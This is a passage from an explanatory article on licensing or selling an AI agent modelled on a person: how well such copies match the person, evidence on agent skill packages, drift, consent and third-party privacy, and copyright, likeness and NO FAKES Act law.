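On an outcome with the average correlation, the copies accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues also measured how close each copy's answers were to its person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The copies scored 0.748, a base model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

Much of the gap between 85% and 0.20 exists because the two figures measure different things. Park and colleagues' figure is the share of answers that matched, and the correlations in their original version compared one person's answers with the copy's across many questions. Peng and colleagues compared people's answers with their copies' answers across the whole group, one question at a time. Suppose Mira and two colleagues rate the seriousness of three faults from 1 to 7, and each has a copy that gives a typical engineer's ratings.

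| | Missing login check | Slow page | Untidy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| First colleague | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Second colleague | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Every copy | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Across the three faults, each engineer's ratings correlate with their copy's at 0.99, because engineers and copies all rate a missing login check as worse than untidy code. The copies also match five of the nine ratings exactly. For any single fault, however, the copies' ratings don't show which engineer is stricter, because all the copies give the same rating. Peng and colleagues count the correlation in such cases as zero. The consultancy is paying for what distinguishes Mira from other engineers, so it should care most about the comparison across people.

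The studies also differed in their questions, source material and models, and the 0.20 isn't adjusted for people's own inconsistency. Better models alone don't seem to be enough to produce a close match. Peng and colleagues tried models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. A conventional statistical model, trained on up to 650 other participants' real answers to the same question, stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers may not contain much information about how someone will respond to something new.

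Peng and colleagues had found that their copies' answers were closer to the base model's than to the person's. Park and colleagues' revision answers part of this criticism. Copies made from interviews and surveys agreed with the person they were based on for 73% of answers, and with a generic simulation for 64%. Copies made from demographics alone still leaned towards the generic answer. Detailed material about a person can therefore produce a copy that predicts their attitudes, at least on the subjects the material covers.

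A strong base model can also make a copy less faithful. Peng and colleagues found that their copies showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represented. If Mira's agent spots an attack she has never heard of, the bank gets a better review, but a client of the consultancy who asks what Mira would have advised gets the wrong answer.

Neither study tests professional judgement. To find out whether the agent decides like Mira, a buyer would need to test it on cases she has already decided and the agent hasn't seen. Mira would have to decide some of them again, to show how consistent she is, and the buyer would have to run the bare base model on all of them.

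### Doing the work as well as the person

Zhou and colleagues report no test of fidelity or usefulness for COLLEAGUE.SKILL, and they don't claim that its packages improve anyone's work. They suggest testing whether a package catches the same review issues as the expert it came from. For now, the nearest evidence comes from skill packages in general.

Good packages help on average. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without packages written by people with relevant expertise, and used programs to check the results. Over 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Tasks in natural science gained 28.8 points and those in software engineering only 11.6, probably because models already know more about ordinary programming. This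 is a concern for anyone selling code review rules, because a current model may well follow some of them unprompted, such as Mira's first rule, to check who can log in. Her package is worth most where she knows something less common.

Results also depend on who or what wrote the package. In the same study, three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with packages they had written themselves than with no package. Some of the packages were confidently wrong, and the agents never opened others. *The Regression Tax* (2026) cites similar work by Huang, who found that packages written by language models for data science tasks helped about as often as they hurt. But a model can write useful packages if it has good sources. *Repo-To-Skill* (2026) describes an agent that condensed 1,000 widely used machine-learning repositories into more than 5,000 checked skills. With the same model and budget,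 the skills raised its scores on the research benchmarks PaperBench by 34.4% and MLE-bench by 134.3%. A package drawn from Mira's records also has real sources, so its quality should depend largely on those records and on whether anyone checks the result.

Averages also hide tasks where packages lower scores. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, packages lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of SkillsBench, by as much as 39.3 points. Such drops occurred where the model already did well and the package gave it conflicting guidance.

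Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, examined how this happens. They ran the same agent on the same task with different packages or none, and looked for cases where a package made the difference. They confirmed 125 failures and 182 cases in which the agent succeeded but used far more resources. The packages behind the failures were usually on topic. In 86 of the 125, a relevant-looking package led the agent to get a required part of the task wrong or leave it out, so a buyer can't vet a package just by checking that its title is relevant. Many of the inefficient successes came from long checklists that the agent treated as compulsory. Because the researchers searched for failures, these counts don't show how common they are.

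A package can also suit one model and harm another. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a package written around a strong agent lowered the weaker GPT-5.4 mini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0% to 39.5%, because it left out steps that the strong agent took without being told. On the same tasks, the package raised the still weaker GPT-4.1 mini's score from 15.5% to 25.5%, and a version adapted to that model raised it to 48.5%. An expert's notes are likely to have similar gaps, since experts often leave out what seems obvious to them. If the bank runs Mira's rules on a cheap model, somebody may need to add the steps Mira left out.

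An agent may also fail to find the right package. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which packages to load. When they had to search a collection of 34,000 that didn't include the ones written for the task, they did little better than with no packages. The bank would do better to load Mira's package automatically for every review than to leave the agent to find it in a large library.

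These studies compare an agent with a package to the same agent without it, and none of them compares the agent with the expert. Suppose the bank collects 100 old pieces of code with known faults. The agent catches 70 without Mira's package and 78 with it, and Mira catches 82. The bank is paying for the eight extra catches, which still leave the agent four short of Mira. But if the agent and Mira have only 65 catches in common, the agent misses 17 faults that she finds and finds 13 that she misses. It would then be nearly as good as Mira at the work without being much like her. That may not matter to the bank, but it should matter to the consultancy, which is selling Mira's opinion.

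### Drift

Any match between Mira and her agent holds only for the date of the test. The difference that grows between them afterwards is called drift. Suppose that, a year after the sale, Mira learns from an attack through a borrowed software library to check outside code before anything else. The bank's copy still starts with logins. The copy has also changed in ways that Mira hasn't, because the bank's staff have been correcting it and it has stored lessons from their projects.

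Brunet explains it with a simple model of how a person or an agent changes:

σ(t+1) ~ K(σ(t), c(t), x(t))

Here σ(t) is the person's state at time *t*, including memories, dispositions and commitments, *c* is the situation, and *x* is events with lasting consequences. *K* is how experience changes the individual, and ~ means that the next state is probabilistic. A copy reproduces σ at one moment. Even if it did so perfectly, it would start to diverge from Mira on its first day, because it would meet different events and because a language model that adds notes to a file doesn't learn as she does, so its *K* is different.

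Brunet concludes that a copy should give the range of responses that the person might give, in the right proportions, but shouldn't have to predict everything the person later does. Climate models similarly describe typical weather without forecasting the weather on a particular day. Brunet proposes this as what to measure, but offers no experiment to show that any copy meets the standard.

None of the studies above follows a person and their copy over the years, but some results suggest which parts of a copy go out of date fastest. A person's manner seems to change slowly. When Guo and colleagues gave their best copy more of the volunteer's message history, its replies became more like the real ones until the history reached back about eight years. Older messages brought no further gain and perhaps a slight loss. The study measured overlap in wording for only one person, so eight years is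 only a rough guide.

A copy's knowledge of current events and of the person's daily life goes out of date almost at once. In Shi and colleagues' chats, acquaintances consistently caught the AI by asking about recent events, such as the last Super Bowl halftime show, or where their friend was at that moment. A search tool would now let the AI look up the halftime show, but not the friend's whereabouts.

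Procedures fall somewhere in between, and they can fail even if the person hasn't changed. *EconSkills* (2026) tested packages that guide agents through websites to official economic data. Packages matched to the task helped in 27 of 100 comparisons and hurt in 12. They sometimes failed because a site had changed since someone recorded the route. Mira would notice a redesigned page and find another way, but her package would keep giving the old directions until somebody corrected it.

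The agent can also change when its base model does. Park and colleagues warn that a closed model's behaviour may differ between versions, and the older GPT-4o distorted their participants' answers in different ways from Claude Opus 5.5. A recipient's agent could therefore change overnight even though nobody has edited Mira's files.

Updating the copy from Mira's newer records would make it more like her again, but only if she keeps supplying them. Someone would also have to decide what to do with whatever the copy has learned at the bank. Wellyanto and colleagues regard merging the separate histories of a person and an agent as an unsolved problem. The bank could reasonably decline the update and keep the rules it tested, since a stable checklist may be more useful for code review than a current likeness. The consultancy can't do the same if it tells clients they are getting Mira's present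 view. After her death, her heirs could keep the agent as it was when she died or let it go on learning, but they would have no living Mira to compare it with.

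## Whose consent is needed and what it can cover

None of the three firms can fairly copy Mira's agent without her consent. She works for herself, so no employer is pressing her to give it, and she can take her time. But she would be consenting in advance to answers the agent would give to people she hasn't met, and those answers would be based partly on messages that other people wrote.

### What Mira can agree to

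The standard for informed consent comes from medicine, where a patient must be able to make the decision, have adequate information and choose freely. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that generative AI strains this standard in three ways, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap. Their argument mostly concerns large models trained on many people's data. An agent built from one willing person's data is an easier case, and the problems affect some of its parts much more than others.

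Consent is hard to scope because nobody can foresee everything a generative system will produce from their data. A voice actor may agree to a model that reads audiobooks, and the same model can then produce a political endorsement or financial advice in the actor's voice. This is a small problem for Mira's review rules, because the bank will use them to comment on code and she can easily imagine a bad comment. The answers of the consultancy's stand-in are harder to foresee, since a client could ask it about a rival's product or whether to fire an engineer. Her cloned voice could say anything somebody types.

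A recipient can also work out facts that aren't in the records. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, whose software identified pregnant customers from their purchases. One father learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy only after Target sent her advertisements for baby products. Mira's messages might let the software company infer that she was short of money one year, which she would never have agreed to tell it.

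Timing is also a problem, because Mira consents once while the agent keeps running and changing. In a large model, one person's data leave traces that developers can't easily remove. This is less of a problem for Mira, because her adapter is a separate file that its holder can delete whole, though getting a recipient to delete it may be hard. Gradual change is a bigger problem. Pistilli and Trevelin use the term "consent decay" for the weakening link between a person's original permission and later uses of their data. If the bank's staff edit Mira's rules for three years, the package may still carry her name when half of the rules are no longer hers. Mira will have changed too, and may disagree with advice she was once happy to license.

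In the autonomy trap, a free choice to share data reduces the person's later choices. For example, a lender's software may use the financial history someone shared to refuse them credit. Mira's agent could compete with her for work, and clients who know only the agent may expect her to behave like it. The software company could also ask its copy what fee Mira would accept before negotiating with her, though the studies of copied judgement give little reason to trust the answer. These effects don't make her consent invalid, since people also limit their future choices when they sign an exclusive contract. But she should know about them before she agrees, and charge for them.

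### Agreeing to answers that don't exist yet

Pistilli and Trevelin say that the scope problem makes informed consent impossible. That would follow if consent required a person to foresee every output, but other fields don't require this. Research biobanks, which store blood samples and health records for future studies, commonly ask donors to agree to a broad category of research, because nobody has designed most of the studies yet. UK Biobank's roughly half a million participants agreed to health-related research in general. Some projects go further and offer dynamic consent, telling participants about new uses and letting them change their choices.

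Biobanks can reasonably ask for such broad consent partly because somebody checks each proposed study and the results describe groups without naming participants. The consultancy's agent, by contrast, would answer in Mira's name, and nobody would check its uses unless she did. Broad consent seems reasonable for the bank, which wants a limited kind of output and could leave her name off it. For the consultancy, she would need something like the biobank's check. Hosted access could provide this by letting her see what kinds of question clients were asking and refuse a new use.

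Pistilli and Trevelin also mention a more promising account of consent, from the ethicist Catherine Flick, as a "waiver of normative expectations". People normally expect others not to read their mail or speak in their name, and when they consent, they give up one of these expectations for a particular purpose. On this account, Mira doesn't have to predict the agent's answers, but she has to know which expectation she is giving up. She could let the bank apply her rules and still expect it not to tell anyone that she had approved the code.

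Asking Mira again from time to time would help with consent decay, but people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them. If the consultancy asked her to approve every new client, she would probably soon be approving them all without reading the requests. The consultancy would do better to ask again when the purpose or the audience changes, and otherwise about once a year.

### The people in the messages

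Mira can consent only for herself, but her messages also contain the words of colleagues, clients and friends. Wellyanto and colleagues built their stand-in from the lead author's archive of 434,085 messages, and none of his 2,949 correspondents had explicitly agreed to the use of their messages. He wrote 38.9% of the messages, and other people wrote the other 265,000 or so. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer, so many of the correspondents hardly knew him. Others were close friends who had confided in him, some of whom had since died.

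Only the study's lead author read the raw messages, which stayed on his device. He filtered out sensitive conversations by hand and replaced names with codes before anything went to Google's cloud service. The team destroyed the processed messages after the study. A facilitator watched every game, ready to stop it if the AI revealed something about a friend, which never happened. Few people who sell an agent will take this much care. Sellers who hand over the messages also can't promise to destroy them, because the recipient has a copy.

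Correspondents may object even if nothing leaks. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it to a setting with different norms can wrong them. Wellyanto and colleagues use the theory to argue that someone who writes to a friend in a private channel hasn't agreed to let the message go to a service with different rules on storage, training and legal access. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes. Suppose a client once told Mira that anyone could open his company's customer database, and asked her to fix it. In each row below, the information stays the same but the recipient and the terms change.

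| What happens to the message | Who receives it | On what terms | Would the client expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira reads it | Mira | In confidence, to fix the fault | Yes |
| Mira's own agent searches it | Mira, and perhaps a model provider | In confidence, to help with her work | Perhaps |
| The bank licenses a rule drawn from it | The bank, without the client's name | To check other code | Probably, since engineers learn from past jobs |
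| The software company buys it | A firm the client has never dealt with | To use as it likes | No |

The theory is less helpful where customs are still forming. If most people come to expect their friends' assistants to read everything, such a search will no longer break a norm, even though nobody asked those people for consent.

### ChatGPT in Apple Messages

People argued over one such custom in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. The user must install it and grant several permissions, including access to the whole disk. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*, it can also report from the message archive whom the user talks to and what about.

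The strongest objections concerned the user's contacts. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, quotes the security expert Paul Walsh, who compared the plugin to spyware and complained that his contacts would never learn that he had given a third party access. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout found the word "spyware" a little too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but he still saw a significant risk. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, Martin Shelton points out that contacts could always take screenshots, so privacy already depended on who received the messages. He adds that AI amplifies the risk. A search can cover everything a contact has written in ten years, whereas a screenshot exposes only one exchange that somebody chose to capture.

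OpenAI replied that ChatGPT reads messages only when a user's request calls for them, builds no index of them and keeps conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user stores a conversation in the cloud, OpenAI's usual retention rules apply to any messages in it, and ChatGPT may also use those messages in what it remembers about the user. The practices OpenAI describes limit how much it collects, but they don't meet the main objection that contacts receive no notice and have no way to refuse.

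Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney Client Text Message* recommends that lawyers who text their clients approve each outgoing message and avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. Mira's clients could be similarly careful from now on, but they can do nothing about what they wrote to her years ago.

### Redaction, notice and refusal

Redaction works best on know-how. Mira's rule about logins is just as useful without the client's name. A stand-in loses more, because much of its information about people depends on who they are. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that removing names can limit what such a system recalls. Removing a name also doesn't always hide the person. If Mira wrote about "the dentist who keeps his passwords on the fridge", his other acquaintances would recognise him.

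Wellyanto and colleagues regard notice as the minimum, but it is awkward to carry out. The lead author would have had to write to nearly 3,000 people, including old matches from dating apps. Notice alone also gives people little recourse except to stop writing.

Wellyanto and colleagues therefore want messaging platforms to provide the controls, because a platform can notify the other person, honour a refusal for one conversation and cancel access later. Software can easily get around such controls, as the August plugin does by reading a copy of the archive on the user's own machine. Wellyanto and colleagues leave open whether each correspondent must agree to access or only not have refused it. Requiring agreement would protect people better, but nobody can reach everyone in a ten-year-old archive.

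A refusal must also have limits. The client should be able to keep his words out of Mira's agent, but not to stop her from using what she learned on the job. A sensible rule would be stricter the more of the material she shares. Mira could search her own archive after telling the people she is still in touch with. She could license rules drawn from it once she had removed anything that identified a client. She should hand over the messages themselves only if the people who wrote them agree, and leave out every conversation for which she can't get that agreement, so the software company would probably receive very few.

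### When a duplicate is acceptable

Fenwick and Jurcys start from a more general test, the minimally viable permissibility principle, which the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced in 2024. It covers *digital duplicates*, meaning partial copies of real people that can act with some independence. Under the principle, making and using a duplicate is permissible if:

- the person copied gives informed consent to its creation and continued use;
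- it does at least some good;
- the people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- somebody takes appropriate steps to limit the risks;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person.

Danaher and Nyholm offer these as sufficient conditions, so a duplicate that fails one of them may still be acceptable. Their fairly high standard for consent requires that the person know who is making the copy and why, be able to try it out and veto it before release, and agree again if its form or use changes. Trying out the copy is a practical way to address the scope problem. Mira can't read every future answer, but she can ask the stand-in a hundred typical client questions and count how many of its answers she would be willing to sign.

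The bank's licence passes easily, though a checklist without Mira's manner may not count as a duplicate. The consultancy's stand-in can pass if clients know they are talking to software and Mira herself takes the call when a client has just lost its customers' data and wants her judgement. The software company's request fails because Mira couldn't limit the risks once she had handed over the messages. Danaher and Nyholm suspect that limiting the risks is the hardest condition for any duplicate to meet, since digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy.

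The principle gives Mira's correspondents little protection. It requires consent only from the person copied, and for everyone else in the archive it requires only that risks be reduced. Fenwick and Jurcys accept the principle's conditions but think ethical discussion is not enough without legal rights that people can enforce and systems designed to protect their data.

Philosophers also disagree about how duplicates affect a person's value. Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, answers critics of an earlier paper in which he and Danaher discussed whether duplicates would make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. A friend's attention may be valuable partly because it is limited. If the consultancy's clients value Mira's time for the same reason, a stand-in that serves fifty of them at once could lower the price of her time. The stand-in could still meet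 the condition that a duplicate do some good, because the clients would benefit.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), a larger group that includes Nyholm and Jurcys, have since proposed a more flexible approach. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, they treat duplicates as tools for particular settings and judge them by harm and proportionality. They add four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can differ between, say, medicine and entertainment. This flexibility suits Mira's case, where the three requests carry very different risks, but it also makes it easier for a firm to decide that an inconvenient value matters little in its own line of business. The group claims in its subtitle only to be moving "towards" a consensus. One member, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, says in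 sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* that people should always get consent before making such a model, but that there is no agreement on the ethics of going ahead without it.

### The dead and public figures

After the education consultant Zhang Xuefeng died, developers turned his interviews and writings into a package that Caixin Global calls Zhang Xuefeng.skill. He can no longer consent, and it is unclear whether his family or his company agreed to the package.

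The best basis for copying someone who has died is permission they gave while alive. The researchers who built a duplicate of the philosopher Daniel Dennett got his explicit consent to particular uses, even though he had been publishing for decades. Dennett also wanted to outlaw what he called "counterfeit people", so his agreement to one experiment was clearly not general permission to copy him.

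Companies could ask their users for such permission now, while the users can still answer. *Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving* (Adewuyi, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Meta obtained a US patent on a system that simulates a person's social media presence from their past interactions. A patent is far from a product, but Adewuyi wants ethical rules in place before anyone deploys the system.

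If the dead person left no instructions, relatives are the obvious people to ask for consent. They knew the person and may suffer most from a bad copy, but they may also want the money or disagree among themselves. Methuku and Myakala observe that developers build many copies of the dead from public data without explicit approval from the person or the family. Relatives should at least be able to stop a copy that the person never authorised, but their approval is weaker evidence of the person's wishes than the person's own consent would be. They also can't consent for third parties. Mira's family might inherit her messages, but her clients confided in Mira, and most of those clients would still be alive and could object for themselves.

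For people who never gave consent, Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period after death. They borrow a figure of about 70 years from copyright law, without insisting on it, and allow exceptions such as research on public figures. In Zhang's case, the period would end in 2096. A wait that long makes more sense for his manner than for his know-how, because his family will care for decades about how others portray him, while his advice on choosing a university course is useful for only a few years.

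By publishing his advice, Zhang accepted that strangers might study it, repeat it and act on it, but not that they might attribute new statements to him. Students could always watch his interviews and guess what he would recommend to them. A package that lists his published rules, with the source and date of each, stays close to what he allowed. But if it answers a worried parent in the first person, with his turns of phrase, it uses his authority to support advice he never gave, perhaps about a course that didn't exist when he died. Software such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL already writes know-how and manner to separate files, so developers could publish Zhang's rules and leave out the imitation.

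## What the law lets a person own, license or sell

Different laws cover the voice, text, messages and methods of Mira's agent, and some of what makes it valuable has no legal protection, so she can't own it the way she owns her laptop. A contract to sell "my AI agent" would therefore transfer less than either side might expect. A buyer can check each part by asking whether Mira could stop a stranger from using it. If she couldn't, the buyer probably couldn't either, and would be paying mainly for the files and her cooperation.

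| Part of the agent | Law that mainly applies | What Mira can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice or face | Likeness or personality rights | License it; whether she can sell it depends on the place |
| Documents and messages she wrote | Copyright | License or sell them, unless an employer owns them |
| Messages other people wrote | Their copyright, and data protection law | Keep and read them, but rarely sell them |
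| Rules that a model drew from her records | Contract, and copyright in her own wording | Charge for access |
| Confidential methods | Trade secret law | License them on condition of secrecy |
| Adapter | Unsettled; mostly contract and secrecy | License the file |
| Style and judgement | Often none | Sell her time or her cooperation |

### Writings, methods and style

Mira owns the copyright in a design document from the moment she writes it, unless she writes it for an employer. Copyright protects her wording but not her ideas, and the US Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation. She could stop a rival from reprinting her three-page explanation of why logins come first, but not from telling its engineers to check logins first.

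Copyright protection for a skill package is also weaker because a model usually writes it. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office advised in 2025 that giving a model instructions doesn't generally make someone the author of what it produces. If a program wrote the bank's file from Mira's old comments, she has rights in the sentences it took from her and in whatever she rewrote, but the rest may belong to nobody. The bank would still owe her what it agreed to pay, but the contract binds only the bank. If the file leaked, she might have little legal recourse against a stranger who copied it.

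Copyright also limits what Mira can do with the messages she received. The writer of a letter keeps the copyright even though the recipient owns the paper. In 1987, the novelist J. D. Salinger stopped a biographer from quoting his unpublished letters, which their recipients had given to university libraries. Mira's clients are in a similar position to Salinger where their messages are original enough for copyright to apply.

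Trade secret law can protect a method itself. Under similar tests in the United States and the EU, the information must be valuable because it isn't generally known, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The instruction "Check who can log in" would fail because every competent reviewer knows it. A list of forty unusual faults that Mira has found in payment systems might pass if she shares it only with people who promise to keep it confidential, but it would stop being a secret once she put it in a public gallery. The law also allows others to discover the same thing independently, and American law allows them to work it out from a product they obtained honestly. A customer who reconstructed Mira's list by questioning her hosted agent might therefore be within the law unless the contract forbade it. Some of the methods may also be her old employers' secrets, which she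 can't license.

No general rule gives Mira ownership of how she phrases things or how she weighs one risk against another. The US Copyright Office considered protection for artistic style in its 2024 study of digital replicas and advised Congress against it. Lawmakers have reason to hesitate, because engineers learn by imitating other engineers. If Mira owned her way of reviewing code, trainees she had taught might need her permission to do their jobs.

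Mira has more protection when a firm falsely claims that she is involved. Laws on false endorsement, unfair competition and consumer deception can apply when a firm uses her name to sell something she never approved. An anonymous text agent that reviews code just as she does is probably lawful, but the same agent advertised as "Mira's judgement" may not be.

### What the NO FAKES Act would let Mira license

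The United States has no general federal right over copies of a person's voice or face. The Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026, S. 4591) would create one for everyone, famous or not. The terms described here are from the version the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in June 2026, which differs in places from the bill introduced in May.

Under the bill, Mira would have the right to authorise the use of a digital replica of her voice or visual likeness. The bill calls this a property right but doesn't let her assign it (transfer it permanently) while she is alive. The committee added that nobody could take it from her through bankruptcy, a court order or any other involuntary transfer. She could license all or part of it, exclusively or to several firms at once.

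A licence from a living adult would last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" of the replica. The May version let a representative sign for a living adult, but the committee's version requires the person's own signature, so Mira's manager couldn't sign for her, and presumably her agent couldn't either.

Suppose the consultancy wants to use Mira's cloned voice. The description "answering clients' questions about software security on calls hosted by the consultancy" would probably be specific enough, while "any purpose in any medium" probably wouldn't be. The bill doesn't define how specific a description must be, so courts would have to decide doubtful cases. The requirement only partly solves the problem of consenting to speech that doesn't exist yet, because the parties must name the kind of use but Mira doesn't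 have to hear or approve what the voice says.

A licence from a person under 18 can last at most five years, ends when they turn 18, and needs court approval. None of the limits for adults or minors applies to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas, so a union could negotiate a longer term or a different way of describing uses. Mira works for herself and has no union, so the limits would apply to her.

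The ten-year cap is also weaker than it looks. The bill doesn't stop Mira from signing another licence when the first expires. The consultancy could keep using material made under the old licence on the same terms, such as a training video narrated by her clone, but it would seem to need a new licence to generate new speech. The rest of the contract would also remain in force, including any permission to use her review rules.

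After her death, the right would pass to her heirs, who could sell it even though she couldn't. It would last ten years and could be renewed for five years at a time if the holder had made authorised public use of her voice or likeness in the preceding two years. It would end no later than 70 years after her death. If Mira died in 2040, an heir who did nothing with her voice would lose the right in 2050, while one who kept using it could hold the right until 2110. This favours heirs who exploit a voice over heirs who would rather it not be used.

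A person who knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe $5,000 per work, and a company other than an online service would owe $25,000. If such a company published three videos in Mira's cloned voice, it would owe her at least $75,000, or her actual losses plus its profits from the videos if that was more. A label saying AI made the videos would be no defence. The bill also covers distributing a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of a specifically identified person, which could include Mira's voice model if somebody put it online. The bill would not make a general voice-cloning service liable merely because a customer misused it.

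### Why a text-only agent falls outside the bill

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". It must also be part of a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission. A typed conversation may be a transmission, but it contains no voice or face. The definition therefore does not cover an agent that answers in text, however well it imitates Mira's reasoning. It also does not cover her knowledge module, her memory store or an adapter trained on her writing.

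The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, described the bill more broadly in June, saying it would create a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style". The bill's definition doesn't mention style, and a court would have to read it very broadly to cover a turn of phrase.

The consultancy could therefore avoid liability under the bill by switching off the voice and letting clients type. Mira might find the text version more intrusive, because her clients pay for her opinion, not her voice. Even a voice agent might fall outside the bill in some settings, since liability depends on making the replica available to the public, and a private call with one client may not count.

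### The block in the Senate and the argument over speech

The NO FAKES Act was not law in early December 2026. The text introduced on 20 May was the fourth version in about three years, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

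Even if the bill passed tomorrow, it would take effect only after 180 days, and its licensing rules would apply only to contracts signed after enactment. Mira should therefore not sign a twenty-year voice licence now in the hope that Congress will shorten it.

The main objection is that the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The bill borrows notice and takedown from American copyright law, which lets a platform avoid liability by removing material after a complaint. In a second article, EFF reports that it and nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, urged the committee not to advance the bill in that form. The groups argue that platforms will remove satire, parody and news because misjudging a complaint could cost up to $750,000 per work. *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (Inserra, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar objection.

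The sponsors reply that the bill already leaves room for such speech. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, cites exclusions based on the First Amendment, an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, and a new procedure for contesting removals. The exclusions cover news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, and many documentary and biographical uses. The bill's supporters include record companies, film studios, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and OpenAI.

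The bill's text supports part of each side's case. A platform that has made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules would owe $25,000 per work, and the $750,000 maximum applies only to one that hasn't. But a platform that refused to remove a parody might have to argue in court that it had made that effort. The bill also gives some protection to a platform that reasonably believes the material isn't a replica, but none to one that correctly identifies a replica and wrongly takes it for satire, which is the mistake the critics worry about.

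The procedure for contesting a removal is also harder to use than it appears in the sponsors' summary. The person who posted the material must sign by hand in front of a notary and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. A film studio can easily do this, but a person who posted a joke about a senator will probably give up. According to Holland & Knight (2026), some senators who voted for the bill shared the concern about legitimate speech and agreed to work with the sponsors on it.

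EFF's other objection is that people could sign away their own faces and voices. Its letter gives the examples of a background actor signing a release on set and an ordinary user clicking through a platform's terms. A living person couldn't transfer the right permanently, but an exclusive ten-year licence could still leave someone unable to use their own cloned voice for much of a career. Requiring a signature may not help much, since American law generally accepts electronic ones. Requiring the licence to describe the uses specifically would protect people better, if courts enforced it.

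### Rules outside the federal bill

Existing likeness laws differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| Place | What it covers | After death | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Commercial use of name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness; certain digital replicas of the dead | 70 years | Yes |
| New York | Name, portrait, picture or voice in advertising or trade; certain digital replicas of the dead | 40 years | Yes |
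| Denmark | Realistic digital imitations of physical characteristics | 50 years in the 2025 draft | Government introduced a bill in October 2026 |
| China | Name, portrait and voice, among other personal interests | No fixed term; close relatives may sue | Yes, since 2021 |

California and New York also have nearly identical laws on contracts for digital replicas, both in effect since 1 January 2025. They make a clause unenforceable if three conditions all hold: it lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person wasn't represented by a lawyer or a union. If Mira's lawyer negotiated a vague clause with the consultancy, these laws wouldn't make it unenforceable, whereas the federal bill would require a specific description even then. Lawmakers had performers in mind, but the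 laws cover personal or professional services in general, so an engineer could try to rely on them.

People who aren't famous can also use the older laws. In 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue state-law claims against Lovo, a company they accused of selling clones of their voices. But like the federal bill, these laws mostly protect recognisable attributes such as a name, face or voice. A text agent that only reasons as Mira does probably wouldn't break them, though one that uses her name in its advertising might.

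The federal bill would override some state claims about replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but not claims that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. Holland & Knight cite Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses, as an example of a law that would survive. The Californian and New York contract laws took effect one day before the cut-off, so they would apparently survive too. A state would have much less freedom to pass a new law in 2028, for example in response to a new kind of voice agent.

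Denmark has put its proposal in copyright law. The draft the government put out for consultation in July 2025 added a section 73a, which Mondaq describes as a ban on publicly sharing deepfakes of a person's "personal, physical characteristics" without consent. It covers everyone, including foreigners. It doesn't ban making a replica in private, and a text agent has no physical characteristics to imitate.

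The Danish law was expected to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to a summary from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), but the government didn't introduce the bill until October. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped that the law would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). By 7 December, Olson's *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (2026) referred to a "new deepfake regime", but anyone who wants to rely on the law should confirm that parliament has passed it and check the starting date.

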